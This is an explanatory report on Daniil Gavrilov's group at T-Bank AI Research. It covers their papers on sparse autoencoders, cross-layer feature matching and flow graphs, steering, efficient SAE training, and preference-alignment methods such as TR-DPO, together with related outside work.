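# Daniil Gavrilov and T-Bank AI Research: sparse autoencoders, steering and preference alignment

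## The laboratory, its publications and its path to interpretability

Daniil Gavrilov is a machine-learning researcher at T-Bank AI Research, the laboratory of the Russian online bank T-Bank. He is listed last on most of the laboratory's papers about language models, which by custom in the field marks the senior author. Since 2024 those papers have dealt mostly with interpretability, which means working out what a trained network computes inside, and with alignment, here in the narrow sense of training a model to give the answers people prefer.

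The employer goes by several names. Tinkoff Bank renamed itself T-Bank in 2024, so the laboratory's older papers and code may appear under Tinkoff. The bank is part of the T-Technologies group, which recent papers shorten to "T-Tech" in their affiliations. T-Technology Group presents the work as its own on its research site, with the bank's name and licence number in the footer. Gavrilov's profile on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists him as a member of both a "T-Bank-AI" and a "T-Tech" organisation.

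In July 2024 T-Bank (2024) announced Omut AI, a joint laboratory with Central University, a new university supported by the bank and other large Russian companies, and named Gavrilov its head. The laboratory planned to work on alignment, the foundations of language models, and models that handle text, sound and images together, and to publish its results openly. T-Bank said T-Bank AI Research had produced more than 20 conference and workshop papers in three years, which would date the group to about 2021.

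Two of Gavrilov's regular co-authors led their own teams in April 2025. Nikita Balagansky headed LLM Foundations (T-Bank, 2025), and Boris Shaposhnikov headed AI Alignment (T-Bank, 2025). Balagansky is a co-author of nearly all the interpretability papers, while Alexey Gorbatovski is first author of the two main alignment papers. T-Technologies now has one "Foundational AI Research" team for interpretability, alignment, model architectures, multimodal models and reinforcement learning.

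Gavrilov has said very little in public about why he does this work. His Hugging Face profile lists his AI interests only as "hustle", and his one substantive statement is a quotation in the Omut AI announcement. There he says that current systems have limits and that even the largest laboratories face open questions, including how to use models safely, adapt them better to new tasks and make their interaction with people smoother. He adds that Russia needs its own basic AI research. He doesn't mention interpretability, and his remarks hardly amount to a position on AI risk. The announcement also promises research to keep AI from slipping out of human control, but the press office wrote that part. The clearest motive for the interpretability work comes from Balagansky, who in the April 2025 release imagined an assistant for children that starts giving false or rude answers, and said the aim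 was to notice such failures and fix them without costly retraining.

### From headlines to sparse autoencoders

Daniil Gavrilov's entry in DBLP, a large computer-science bibliography, starts in 2019 with a paper on generating news headlines. Two years later, in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) tried to reduce the well-known tendency of language models at the time to repeat themselves. They fine-tuned a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded less repetitive text, and combined this with an existing training loss that penalises repeats. This reduced repetition further while maintaining the quality of the language model.

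Balagansky first appears in the lab's publications in 2022, as Gavrilov's co-author on *PALBERT*. *PALBERT* added a learned stopping rule to ALBERT, a compact language model that applies the same layer repeatedly. The rule let the model use fewer passes on easy inputs. Also in 2022, *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* used a separate classifier to shift a model's choice of next word towards a desired attribute. In November of that year, Mark Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov posted a paper on interpolating between the weights of fine-tuned language models. Later papers covered diffusion language models, a prompt-tuning method and, in February 2024, a substitute for the attention mechanism that needs less computation. The first paper on preference alignment followed in April 2024, and the first on sparse autoencoders in October.

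Preference training methods usually compare the policy (the model in training) with a fixed reference policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating the reference policy during training as well. One variant mixes some of the policy's weights into the reference policy, and the paper cites the 2022 interpolation paper to justify this.

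The group's papers can be read as showing a steady interest in controlling generated text. They used a reward to discourage repetition in 2021, a classifier alongside the model in 2022, preference pairs in 2024, and later interventions inside the network. This reading is an inference, as no member of the group seems to have described the path that way. The group has also published a good deal of work on efficiency, which does not obviously fit this reading.

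### What a sparse autoencoder does

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back. In Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google that the group uses in many of its experiments, the vector has 2,304 numbers.

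Most of the numbers in the vector don't stand for a single concept, and there is a geometric reason why they might not have to. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but two directions drawn at random typically overlap by only about 1/√2304, or 1/48. A model can therefore give its concepts nearly perpendicular directions and represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then interfere with one another a little, which is tolerable as long as few are present at once. The superposition hypothesis is that models do this. If it holds, the vector represents concepts as directions, and the problem is to find them.

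A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for that search. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, at the AI laboratory of Sber, Russia's largest bank, set out the classic form in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025). An encoder turns the model's vector x into a much longer list of activations,

h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list:

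x̂ = W′h + b′.

Each column of W′ is one feature, a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of h gives its strength on the current token. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the activations, which drives most of them to zero. The formula does not specify what each feature means, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs on which a feature is active and guess.

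The weight λ sets a trade-off. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained SAEs on a tiny film-recommendation model whose vectors have 64 numbers. With λ at 0.1, an average of 102 features were active and the SAE explained 96 percent of the variance in the vectors. At 0.3 it was 9 features and 68 percent. At 0.5 the SAE had all but collapsed, with fewer than one active feature on average and 6 percent. They settled on 0.1, where the features also matched film genres best. (That is more active features than the vector has dimensions, so "sparse" is relative to the dictionary of 2,048.)

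Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, so a comma gets as many active features as a word that carries much more meaning. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the number of active features, written l0, can vary from token to token.

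Once a feature has a plausible meaning, one can try to steer the model with it. Steering with an SAE means encoding the vector x, setting the chosen feature to a new value, decoding, and putting the result back into the running model. This also introduces the reconstruction error, since x̂ never quite equals x. A simpler way is to add a multiple of one direction, called a steering vector, directly to x. Either method works only if later layers use that direction, so a feature can track a concept faithfully and still have no influence on the output.

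### The record since 2024

Most of the group's interpretability papers are about SAEs as tools. SAE Match pairs features in different layers, and feature flow graphs follow them through the network. HierarchicalTopK, KronSAE and SAE Boost change how SAEs are trained or extended to new domains. Two other papers use reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning. Among the alignment papers, TR-DPO uses a moving reference policy, and ESSA replaces gradient training with evolutionary search. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

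| First posted | Paper | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | |
| Oct 2024 | Mechanistic Permutability (SAE Match) | ICLR 2025 |
| Feb 2025 | Analyze Feature Flow | ICML 2025 |
| May 2025 | Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation | EMNLP 2025 |
| May 2025 | Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation (KronSAE) | preprint |
| May 2025 | Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets (HierarchicalTopK) | EMNLP 2025 |
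| July 2025 | Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting (SAE Boost) | preprint |
| Sept 2025 | Small Vectors, Big Effects | preprint |
| **Alignment** | | |
| Apr 2024 | Learn Your Reference Model (TR-DPO) | ICLR 2025 |
| Feb 2025 | The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur | ICLR 2025 workshop; ICML 2026 |
| July 2025 | ESSA | preprint |

ICLR, ICML and EMNLP are leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Bibliographies are slow to record the papers they accept. ML Anthology's page *Gavrilov, Daniil* still lists *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* as a workshop paper, although it was revised in May 2026 and is now in the ICML 2026 proceedings. DBLP's list dates from February 2026, so some of the preprints may have been formally published since.

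Gavrilov's Hugging Face page also has two papers from 2026, and neither is about SAEs or preferences. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual procedure samples a group of N answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The risk they analyse is that the group does contain both right and wrong answers, so the model updates, but a rare kind of correct answer happens to be missing. Let μ be the chance that an answer is correct and τ the chance that it is correct in the rare way. The probability of such a miss is

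(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

With μ at 50 percent and τ at 5 percent, this comes to 45 percent for groups of two, 66 percent for groups of eight and 19 percent for groups of 32. Medium-sized groups, the ones that are practical to run, are the worst. The proposed remedy is to multiply each problem's update by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group and γ sets how strongly easy problems lose weight. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with groups of eight, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1 to 70.3 percent.

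The other 2026 paper, *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, is further from this report's main subjects. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) train agents to act in simulated environments from images alone. Such agents often learn by reconstructing each image, but theirs learns by predicting an internal summary of the next image. It beat DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns by reconstruction, on four navigation tasks that require memory. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the researchers made it match the current image's summary instead.

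### Released code and who uses it

The group's SAE release, T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels*, is a set of kernels (low-level routines for graphics processors) that speed up training for TopK and HierarchicalTopK. In T-Tech's own benchmark, with a dictionary of 65,536 features and K at 128, the kernel cut a HierarchicalTopK step from 43.9 milliseconds and 19.8 GiB of memory in ordinary compiled code to 10.6 milliseconds and 2.9 GiB. At that size, the ordinary version would be awkward to run on a modest graphics card, so the kernel makes the method more practical to try. The release includes no trained SAEs. Most of the code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but T-Tech adapted part of the TopK file from a Facebook Research project that allows only non-commercial use. There is little sign of outside use. T-Tech's *flex-sae* page has 11 likes, and a counter at one point showed a single download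 in a month.

Turbo-Alignment, T-Bank's open library for fine-tuning and preference training, has drawn more attention, with 401 GitHub stars according to SourcePulse's *turbo-alignment*. According to T-Bank's release of 25 April 2025, the library includes TR-DPO, the moving-reference method. PyPI's *Turbo-Alignment* page for version 0.0.4 lists DPO (direct preference optimization, the best-known direct alignment algorithm) and several related methods as supported, but not TR-DPO.

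The best evidence of outside use comes from other groups' software. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, supports TR-DPO, and the *TRL documentation* names the paper. Users set the number of training steps between updates of the reference policy and how much of the policy's weights to mix in. A 2026 copy of the documentation at Mintlify lists two limits. The option does not work with PEFT, a family of methods that train only a small number of added weights. It also does not work if the reference policy's probabilities are computed in advance, presumably because the reference keeps changing. EasyDeL, another training library, has settings with the same names, so maintainers outside the bank thought the idea worth including. The number of people who use the option is unknown.

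T-Bank also releases whole models. www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025) reported one that is free for commercial use and can reason at length before it answers. Nothing connects that model specifically to Gavrilov's group. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Balagansky in its references, which shows only that the work has been noticed.

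### Sber, AIRI and the Chinese companies

Other laboratories in Russia also work on SAEs, with rather different aims. Klenitskiy and colleagues at Sber wanted to offer listeners and viewers an "equalizer" for turning a genre up or down. Their best feature for horror films had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre, the best for crime films had 0.29, and the average over 19 genres was 0.44, so such a control would work well for some genres and poorly for others.

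AIRI, a Moscow institute and Sber's research partner, has published both applications and criticism of SAEs. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used features from Gemma-2 2B's residual stream to tell machine-written text from human text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), including AIRI's Ivan Oseledets, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered 9 percent of the features. This criticism matters more for Gavrilov's group because explained variance is also one of the main measures in the HierarchicalTopK paper, and a good score there does not by itself show that the features are real. The artificial data may, however, be harder than what a language model holds, or just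 different from it.

A team at the Chinese company Huawei applied SAEs to audio models in *AudioSAE* (2026). Three members of that team, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and Irina Piontkovskaya, also wrote the text-detection paper that AIRI lists as its own, so this research doesn't divide neatly into Russian and Chinese work. Moscow researchers also build on training methods from Chinese companies. Plyusov and colleagues modify GRPO from DeepSeek, DAPO from ByteDance and CISPO from MiniMax.

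None of this supports a ranking. The AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* credits Sber and AIRI with 440 papers that year, but the figure covers every subject they publish on. T-Bank's group has concentrated on how to train SAEs efficiently and how to connect one layer's features to the next, and has published less on uses for those features outside a language model.

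## Following features across layers and steering with them

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer of a model, and the order of the features in each dictionary is arbitrary. Feature 100 in layer 12 therefore has no known relation to feature 100 in layer 13. Someone who finds a feature for weddings in one layer can't tell whether the next layer has the same feature under another number, an altered version of it, or nothing like it. Gavrilov's group has published two methods for finding out, both of which compare the weights of existing SAEs without running any text through the model.

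### Matching features one to one

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match. It assumes that neighbouring layers have much the same features in a different order, and it searches for the reordering. Let dᵢ be the decoder column of feature i in layer A, and let eⱼ be the decoder column of feature j in layer B. A matching π gives every feature in A exactly one partner in B. SAE Match picks the matching with the smallest total

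Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − e_π(i)‖².

Matching features between layers is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms can solve it without trying every matching, which would be impossible with about 16,000 features per layer. The idea comes from earlier work on aligning two neural networks whose neurons are in a different order. In their main experiments, Balagansky and colleagues also compared the encoder weights and biases. Decoder weights alone did about as well, but encoder weights alone did badly.

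The SAEs they used have JumpReLU thresholds that tend to grow with depth, as does the length of the residual stream vector. Parameter folding moves these thresholds into the weights. For each feature with threshold θ, it divides the encoder weights and bias by θ, multiplies the decoder column by θ and sets the threshold to 1. These changes cancel, so the SAE's output stays the same, but the distances between features change. For example, suppose two features in neighbouring layers have thresholds of 2 and 4, and decoder columns of length 1 in the same direction. The distance between the columns is 0 before folding. Folding gives them lengths of 2 and 4, so the distance becomes 2.

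To match features in layers further apart, one can chain the matchings between adjacent layers. If feature 7 in layer 10 pairs with feature 52 in layer 11, and that pairs with feature 9 in layer 12, then feature 7 in layer 10 is matched to feature 9 in layer 12. An error at any step carries through the rest of the chain.

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma-2 2B using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer of the model. They followed 100 feature paths across 16 layers and had GPT-4o mini compare short machine-written descriptions of the matched features from Neuronpedia, a public website. GPT-4o mini rated each pair "same", "maybe" or "different", making about 1,600 judgements per experiment. Folded matching got better ratings than unfolded matching. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained noticeable for about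 five layers. Chained matchings worked well for nearby layers but became less accurate over longer distances.

In the early layers almost no pairs counted as "same". The authors mainly attribute this to sparsity varying too much there. The SAEs with Neuronpedia descriptions have an average l0 ranging from 59 to 141 in layers 0 to 5, and a dictionary that uses 59 features per token can't be matched neatly with one that uses 125. When the authors chose SAEs with more even l0, the matched features predicted the next layer's vectors much better. Uneven sparsity can't fully explain the result, though, because the average l0 only moves from 68 to 73 between layers 5 and 9, yet "same" ratings only start to rise after layer 10. The authors also suggest that early features may mix several meanings, which would make them hard to describe.

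Another test skipped a layer. The researchers computed the features at one layer, used the matching to renumber them, decoded them with the next layer's SAE and passed on the result. From layer 10 onward, this barely raised the model's prediction error. As a control, they passed on the first layer's own SAE reconstruction without matching, and the matching method at best equalled it. The test therefore mainly shows that a single late layer changes the residual stream rather little.

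Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found features less stable across layers in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, posted the same month. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together. With a minimum correlation of 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share reached 80 percent in later layers. SAE Match had worked best in later layers, but the two results are compatible because the models differ and 0.95 is a strict cutoff.

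However, SAE Match can't represent some of their links, because it has to give every feature one partner, even a feature that the model has just built from two others. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was active almost only when two layer 1 features were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't fit a one-to-one scheme.

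A feature may also have no match in a neighbouring layer because of chance differences in SAE training. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that identically trained SAEs learn different features. If two SAEs for the same layer don't match fully, a missing match between neighbouring layers doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has changed anything.

### Feature flow graphs

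In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues dropped the one-to-one rule. They link each feature to the one with the most similar decoder column, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), so several features can share a predecessor.

They also look inside the layer. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. For a feature in the residual stream after the layer, Laptev and colleagues find the closest feature in the stream before the layer, in the MLP output and in the attention output. They read the similarities as follows, with cutoffs that vary by layer:

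| Previous residual stream | MLP or attention output | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: carried over from the layer before |
| High | High | Processed: already present, then modified |
| Low | High | Newborn: created in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by similarity |

Repeating the step from layer to layer gives a flow graph. One graph traces a particle physics feature from layer 24 back to layer 0. At layer 7, the path reaches a feature with a similarity of 0.30 to the previous stream and 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and classification. The authors label this feature "processed", but it would be "newborn" with a slightly different cutoff, so the labels need some caution.

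Cosine similarity ignores length, so it removes the effect of folding. In the example above, the columns with thresholds 2 and 4 match perfectly again. Laptev and colleagues compared the options on layers 14 and 15. Cosine matching predicted the next layer's vectors best, and folding had almost no effect on which features the assignment method paired.

In the sum that SAE Match minimises over decoder columns, the squared lengths add up to the same total for every matching, so only the products between paired columns matter. If all thresholds in a layer double, all these products double and the best matching stays the same. Folding helps more with transferring activations between layers than with matching. For example, if a feature with threshold 2 has an activation of 6, folding divides the activation by the threshold to get 3. Its partner in the later layer has threshold 4 and decodes this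 as 12, consistent with that layer's larger scale.

The better ratings for folded matches in SAE Match still need explaining, because they depend only on which features are paired. Laptev and colleagues note that folding did change the pairing in one case, when the comparison included the encoder biases. SAE Match's comparison included them, which may explain the better ratings. The later test covers only one pair of layers, so it doesn't settle the question.

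### Do similar features cause one another?

Laptev and colleagues checked the links against real activations from five random tokens in each of 1,000 samples, 250 each from datasets of web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For every active feature, they recorded which of its three closest predecessors were also active. Similarity scores differed clearly between the resulting groups, as the method predicts, but in Gemma the largest group was "From nowhere", in which none of the three predecessors was active. The same feature could also fall into different groups depending on the context.

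A second experiment removed predecessors to see whether the target feature switched off. It used the rescaling formula

h ← h + (r − 1) Σₖ aₖvₖ,

where h is the model's internal vector, vₖ are the decoder columns of the chosen features and aₖ are their activations. At r = 1 nothing changes, at r = 0 the features disappear and at r = 2 their contribution doubles. Since the formula edits the original vector, it doesn't bring in the SAE's reconstruction error.

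The researchers tested 13,106 active features in layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest predecessor worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. This is partly because a layer adds its outputs to the stream, so subtracting a direction from the stream or from an output will usually weaken a target feature with nearly the same direction. In most cases, though, the target switched off only when the researchers removed all its active predecessors, and often it stayed active even then. They conclude that the method misses some causes.

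In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many links between features cosine similarity misses. They studied one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked for triples in which a feature in the residual stream before the layer and a feature in the MLP output together predict a target feature after the layer. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target moved by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 met this threshold. In 88 percent of these, neither predecessor had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to the target. With a cutoff of 0.4, similarity still missed 62 percent.

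Among triples whose MLP feature had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the target, 70 percent showed a strong effect, against 14.5 percent overall. But those triples made up only 6 percent of all the strong effects. Most MLP links in a flow graph are therefore real, but the graph leaves out most of what the MLP does. Graphs may leave out less in larger models. In Gemma-3 4B, 54 percent of strong triples had low similarity, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates there.

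### Steering in several layers

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs to choose features for steering. They describe this as the first use of SAE features from different layers to control a model's output. They reasoned that one large change can push the internal vector far from anything the model normally produces, while several small changes along a feature's path might have the same effect with less damage.

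To test suppression, they chose ten features related to physics, nine of them in layers 18 to 24, and built flow graphs from them, keeping the features whose descriptions still fitted the theme. The model then generated up to 96 tokens from a single opening about the biggest problem in contemporary theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated each text on how much it dealt with scientific concepts and how coherent it was. The score was (1 − topic) × coherence, so a text did well if it was coherent and off topic.

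Intervening in all layers up to a chosen layer worked better than intervening in a single layer, and both worked better than using the ten starting features alone. The results also depended less on r. Strengthening a theme was harder. The researchers started with one feature from layer 12 for each of four themes (anger, mental health, weddings and religion) and had the model continue "I think" for up to 36 tokens. Steering in several layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent.

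The suppression test used one theme and one prompt, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often. The flow graphs also added features to the ten starting ones, so any difference between the two conditions could come from removing more features rather than from how the graphs chose them. A fairer control would remove the same number of related features chosen without a graph. The researchers also did not compare their method with telling the model to avoid physics.

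### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran that kind of comparison on a large scale, using instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per task. A language model rated every steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

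In AxBench, prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, which steers with the average internal vector for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. AxBench steered one layer at a time, so it doesn't refute steering along a flow graph. But its baselines are still the standard for such steering to meet, and Laptev and colleagues didn't test against any of them.

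Several replies argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an output score, which measures whether it pushes the model towards the words one would expect from it. Discarding features with low scores made steering more successful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found the same on three models. On one model, selecting features by output score raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.233, and their own selection rule raised it further.

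Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's machine-written labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several sites, the SAEs matched AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better.

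This is a real improvement, but Jørgensen and Hansen changed the task by starting from concepts that good features covered, whereas AxBench started from a fixed list. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels. Their result supports using SAEs when a suitable feature exists, but one may not exist for the behaviour someone needs to control.

A newer finding gives some support to steering with groups of features. SAEs often split one concept across several dictionary entries. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal, and that similar split features can steer about as well. Flow graphs also group related features, but across layers rather than within one.

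### Labels and side effects

Both of the group's methods rely on feature descriptions, either to judge the matches or to choose which features to steer. These descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they may not match the feature's effect on the output.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked at the weights instead, to test whether a feature promotes a coherent set of words. On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B passed. That figure depends on cutoffs they set partly by hand, but the test does pick out features with real effects. When they removed a feature that passed, the score of its associated word changed more than it did for a comparable feature that failed, in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. In the Gemma models, the pass rate was high in the first layers and lowest in the middle. This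 fits poorly with the suggestion that SAE Match failed in early layers because features there are hard to describe, although promoting related words and having a clear description aren't quite the same.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a feature's label can be accurate at one steering strength but not at another. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, with a feature labelled as the model's disclaimer about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained the disclaimer. At a moderate positive strength, the model often answered like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at twice that strength the disclaimer disappeared.

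Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's other main result is more relevant to steering with many features. Suppressing any one of three features left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three together turned recipes and instructions for changing a tyre into sentence skeletons full of placeholder words. Random changes of similar size rarely did this. The usual automatic checks, which look for loops and odd lengths, did not flag some outputs whose vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety. The features were strongly suppressed in a single layer, so the result may not apply to small changes spread across layers. Laptev and colleagues rated coherence only on the steered prompts, so their tests would have missed damage to other tasks.

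### Learning the links during training

Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by training one dictionary for several layers at once, so a feature has the same number in all of those layers. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a way to track features across layers. They require a new training run, whereas SAE Match and flow graphs work with publicly available SAEs.

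In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) give each layer its own dictionary but train its features to predict the next layer's active features. Training works backwards from the last layer, which learns to reproduce the model's output. It takes about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs.

The researchers compared the method with seven others, including ordinary SAEs and crosscoders, on eight models. They tested steering on sentiment and truthfulness, adjusting each method to change the model's output distribution by the same amount. The new method did best in 15 of 16 cases. On GPT-2 Medium it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.186, compared with 0.167 for crosscoders and 0.139 for ordinary SAEs. Forcing all layers to share one encoder gave the weakest links between layers, so numbering features the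 same way in every layer isn't enough by itself.

Kaneko and colleagues point out that their measures of how well layers correspond partly repeat the training objective. The steering results are therefore better evidence, but they cover only two attributes, in English. The comparison also leaves out SAE Match and flow graphs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain could be had with less compute by matching existing SAEs.

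## Training sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

SAE Match and flow graphs work on SAEs that are already trained, and training them has drawbacks. A researcher has to choose the sparsity in advance, the encoder has to compute every feature on every token, and the dictionary covers only the kind of text in its training data. Between May and July 2025, Gavrilov's group published a remedy for each problem. In May, the group also began to train steering vectors, which need no dictionary.

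### One dictionary for several levels of sparsity

A TopK SAE learns to reconstruct the model's internal vector from K features. If researchers train it with K = 128 and later keep only the 32 strongest features, the reconstruction gets worse because training didn't optimize those 32 to work without the other 96. Researchers who want a short list of features for one purpose and an accurate reconstruction for another therefore train separate SAEs.

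Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, changed the loss so that one SAE can do both. Let x̂ⱼ be the reconstruction from the j largest activations. HierarchicalTopK minimises the average error over every j from 1 to K:

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖².

Suppose x is the sum of three perpendicular features of length 1, with activations 3, 2 and 1. The squared error is 2² + 1² = 5 with the strongest feature alone, 1 with the strongest two and 0 with all three. HierarchicalTopK averages these errors, so its loss is 2. If another dictionary spreads x evenly over three perpendicular features, each with an activation of about 2.16, the errors are 9.33, 4.67 and 0, and the loss is 4.67. Plain TopK with K = 3 counts only the error with all three features, so its loss is 0 for both dictionaries. HierarchicalTopK gives the first dictionary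 a lower loss because its strongest features reconstruct more of x on their own.

The main test used the output of layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, a dictionary of 65,536 features and one billion tokens of web text. Balagansky and colleagues trained one HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 and compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128 active features, and with several JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, not the number for each token. The single SAE matched or beat the separate ones at every number of active features up to 128. BatchTopK kept improving beyond 128, so the advantage is limited to the range used in training.

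Ordinary SAEs do badly at lower K partly because many of their features stop appearing. The researchers called a feature almost dead if it was active less than once in 100,000 tokens. At 128 features per token, all the SAEs had similar numbers of almost dead features, but as K fell, the number rose much faster in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in the HierarchicalTopK SAE. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model predict, from a short description of a feature, which texts would activate it. The model's score for the HierarchicalTopK SAE was almost the same at 128 features per token as at 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 scored worse than those trained at 32.

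The extra terms in the loss add little training time. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for plain TopK in the group's own optimised code and 10.48 in OpenAI's public code. Training one SAE this way instead of three separate ones therefore saves about two thirds of the work. Computing the error at only every eighth value of j did no harm, but every 64th was too few. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one dataset, and that automated scores are only a proxy for human judgement. Their other main measure is explained variance, so the criticism of it in *Sanity Checks* applies here too.

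Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design by other researchers, also add up errors at several sizes, but they nest the dictionary. For example, the first 512 features have to rebuild the vector on their own, then the first 1,024, and so on by doubling. Each feature has a fixed place in this order, which pushes broad concepts to the front and narrower ones further back. HierarchicalTopK ranks the features separately for every token, so the same feature can come first on one token and fiftieth on the next. It offers a choice of sparsity but doesn't sort concepts from broad to narrow.

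### A cheaper encoder

A TopK SAE decodes only K features, but its encoder must compute every feature to find the K largest. For Gemma-2 2B and 65,536 features, encoding takes about 151 million multiplications per token (2,304 × 65,536), while decoding with 128 features takes about 0.3 million.

KronSAE reduces the encoder's share by building features from pairs. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (first posted as *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*), divide the dictionary into h groups called heads. Each head computes m "base" values u and n "extension" values v, and turns every pair into a feature with activation

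zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if uᵢ and vⱼ are both positive, and 0 otherwise.

A head therefore gets mn features from m + n computed values. With m = n = 4, eight values give 16 features, so a dictionary of 16,384 features needs 8,192 encoder directions, half the usual number. With m = n = 8, it needs a quarter of the usual number. The decoder is unchanged, with a separate direction for every feature.

KronSAE could cut encoder computation by more than 40 percent while losing less than 1 percent of explained variance. In one comparison using TopK selection, it explained 81.4 percent of the variance with 32 active features and 85.3 percent with 64, compared with 80.9 and 85.2 percent for the ordinary encoder. With JumpReLU, it explained less than the ordinary encoder, 79.0 percent compared with 81.3 at 32 features and 82.8 percent compared with 84.4 at 64. Larger values of m and n save more computation but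 can make the reconstruction worse.

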